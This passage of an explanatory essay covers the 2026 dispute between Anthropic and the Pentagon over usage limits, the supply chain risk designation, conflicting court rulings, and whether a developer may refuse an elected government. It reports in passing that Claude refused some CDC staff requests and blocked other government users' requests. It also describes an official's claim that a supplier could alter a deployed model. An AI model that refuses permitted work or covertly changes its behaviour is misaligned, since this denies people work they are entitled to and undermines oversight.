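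That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not consider when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

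| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, orders officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces that he will designate the company a supply chain risk |
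| 3 March | Hegseth makes the designation formal, under two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | A California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocks Trump's order and one of the designations |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon |
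| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the February meeting Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on directing private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first would have treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second would have treated it as essential.

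### What the designation does

Congress wrote both laws to stop suppliers from sabotaging government technology, for example by hiding malicious code in a component. A 2010 law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the military's most sensitive computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency refuse a supplier's products and stop its contractors from using them in work for the agency. Under either law, the secretary must state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

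In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained in April that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. An aircraft company, for instance, could use Claude to design an airliner but not in its fighter programme.

Hegseth had announced a much broader restriction on 27 February, writing that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended most of the measures in March.

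### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. The two courts therefore reviewed different government actions.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement, and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
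| Whose sabotage the law covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Why officials acted, according to the court | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice and a chance to respond | Anthropic should have had both beforehand | A prompt chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Unconstitutional retaliation, and unlawful on several other grounds | Lawful, by two votes to one |

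Lin relied heavily on what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". In the Pentagon's four-page justification, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

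Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before it is installed. The government stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that any AI supplier could try this, and that only Anthropic's public objections set it apart.

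The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) looked at much the same history and found "ample support" for the exclusion. It noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that these refusals had more than once blocked government users' requests. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left officials unsure Claude would work when they needed it.

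Lin's account makes both problems look smaller. Claude had refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation in a conversation with a software supplier, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

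The courts disagreed most directly about whether officials would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Lin's answer is persuasive for Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement, since the Pentagon could have had unrestricted AI without cutting Anthropic off from the housing regulator or from contractors' civilian business. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure, and the Pentagon had an ordinary reason to stop buying restricted software if it wanted an unrestricted version. But it could have stopped buying from Anthropic under normal purchasing rules, without calling the company a security risk.

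The appeals ruling could also affect other companies. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a secretary who disliked another company's limits might use the same reasoning against it. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The majority would probably answer that the secretary must still make the findings Congress requires, but that is a weak safeguard if judges accept the findings as readily as they did here.

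Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fits the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April she had been on the panel that refused to suspend the designation. The panel contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war.

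By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies unless a higher court overturns it.

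### May a developer refuse an elected government?

The legal question was whether the government could punish Anthropic for refusing. A ruling either way would not settle whether Anthropic should have refused.

In opposing the refusal, Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument, and most of the reasons for deferring to political institutions support it. Voters can't dismiss Amodei, and if every supplier set its own limits, a commander might have to consult dozens of private policies before an operation. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If his account is right, Anthropic wanted a role in military decisions that few suppliers have.

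Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its best defence is that a supplier can decline a contract without making the customer's decision. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of several products to stop prisons using them in lethal injections. States kept the legal power to execute people, and some adopted other drugs or methods. Hegseth likewise told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

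This defence depends on other suppliers being available. Some states had to postpone executions because nobody would sell them the drugs, so a refusal by many companies can work like a veto. One developer's refusal could have the same effect if its model were far ahead of the rest. By April 2026 officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, which suggests they did not consider all AI models interchangeable.

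Anthropic also wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon on its own conditions, which the Pentagon had a right to reject, as Lin acknowledged. If they had ended the relationship there, the government would have kept its authority over the military and Anthropic its control over what it sells. Instead, the government tried to penalize the refusal heavily enough to change the company's mind, or to warn others.

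Another reply to Hegseth is that a promise to stay within the law offered less protection than it might seem to, because the law permits a lot when legislators have not dealt with a technology. No American statute forbids fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite its policies. Agencies can still buy Americans' personal data in bulk, which Amodei wants Congress to forbid.

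But if Congress has not restricted a military use, the president normally decides whether to allow it, not a software company. Congress's silence may give Anthropic a reason not to take part, but it gives the company no authority to decide for the country. Amodei's two limits also need different defences. Anthropic has expertise on the technical question of whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, though the Pentagon can run its own tests. But Amodei has no more authority than any other citizen over how much surveillance Americans should tolerate, because that is a political question.

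Anthropic's refusal looks more like a limit announced in advance than a veto after a lost vote. The Pentagon had bought Claude for two years under terms that included both limits, and no legislature had voted to require either use. Anthropic then took its objections to court and, in June, asked Congress for laws on both subjects. It could not have switched Claude off to enforce its terms, so its contractual limits ultimately depended on the courts too.

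### How OpenAI and others responded

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. Altman wrote that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that the news site The Information later published.

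In its principles for national security work, OpenAI says that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. It adds that it is neither elected nor a government oversight body. Yet it still sets its own limits, which are similar to Anthropic's but looser. It won't support systems that choose and attack targets without appropriate human judgement, but this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People could approve the type of target, the area and the duration, then let the system act within those bounds.

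OpenAI rules out "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of a government's own population, which may still allow large surveillance programmes that officials have authorised. It also refuses to help governments infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and use them against those people, even though some such uses may be legal. It says that some laws may have to change before it should deploy its models. If it withheld them until legislators acted, it would be doing much the same as Anthropic did.

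The real difference between OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be how much each leaves to officials' judgement. OpenAI's looser terms make a clash less likely, but a future administration could still demand something those terms forbid. OpenAI itself would then have to comply or refuse an elected government.

Google had moved towards military work before the dispute. In 2018 it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, and in February 2025 it dropped the promise. Its executives argued in explanation that democracies should lead in AI and companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Employees of Google and OpenAI nevertheless filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

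Trade associations representing much of the technology industry also supported Anthropic in court. Their brief in California described cancelled contracts and companies struggling to work out which rules applied to them. After the September ruling, one of the groups, CCIA, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had made contractors' position more uncertain. The associations' members want predictable government business, so this support doesn't show that they share Anthropic's views on weapons or surveillance.

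### Which political institution to obey

Deferring to government would not have settled what Anthropic should do, because the answer depended on the branch. Deferring to the administration meant accepting all lawful uses. Deferring to Congress meant obeying its statutes, which neither required Anthropic to sell on those terms nor banned the uses it objected to. Congress had also put conditions on the secretary's power to exclude a supplier, and Lin found that Hegseth had not met the conditions in the 2010 law. Deferring to the courts meant following two rulings with conflicting accounts of why officials had acted.

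When political institutions conflict, a developer can obey the orders that bind it, challenge those it thinks unlawful, and accept the final judgment. Anthropic has done this so far. A harder test would come if the full appeals court and then the Supreme Court ruled against it. Even then, Anthropic could decline to sell Claude to the Pentagon, because the designation excludes the company but doesn't compel it to supply anything.

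The test would be harder still if Congress required AI companies to serve the military on any lawful terms. Anthropic could no longer argue that legislators had left the matter open, or that it was resisting only the executive. If it still refused, it would need a moral justification strong enough to override a democratic decision.

One dispute isn't enough to tell how often such conflicts will arise, and this one may be unusual in how publicly officials and executives attacked each other. Other developers may have abandoned similar limits in private negotiations. But the reprisals, like the government's treatment of some dissenting atomic scientists, give developers a reason to keep quiet about dangers. If they do, legislators who rely on them for information will know less about the uses they have yet to regulate.
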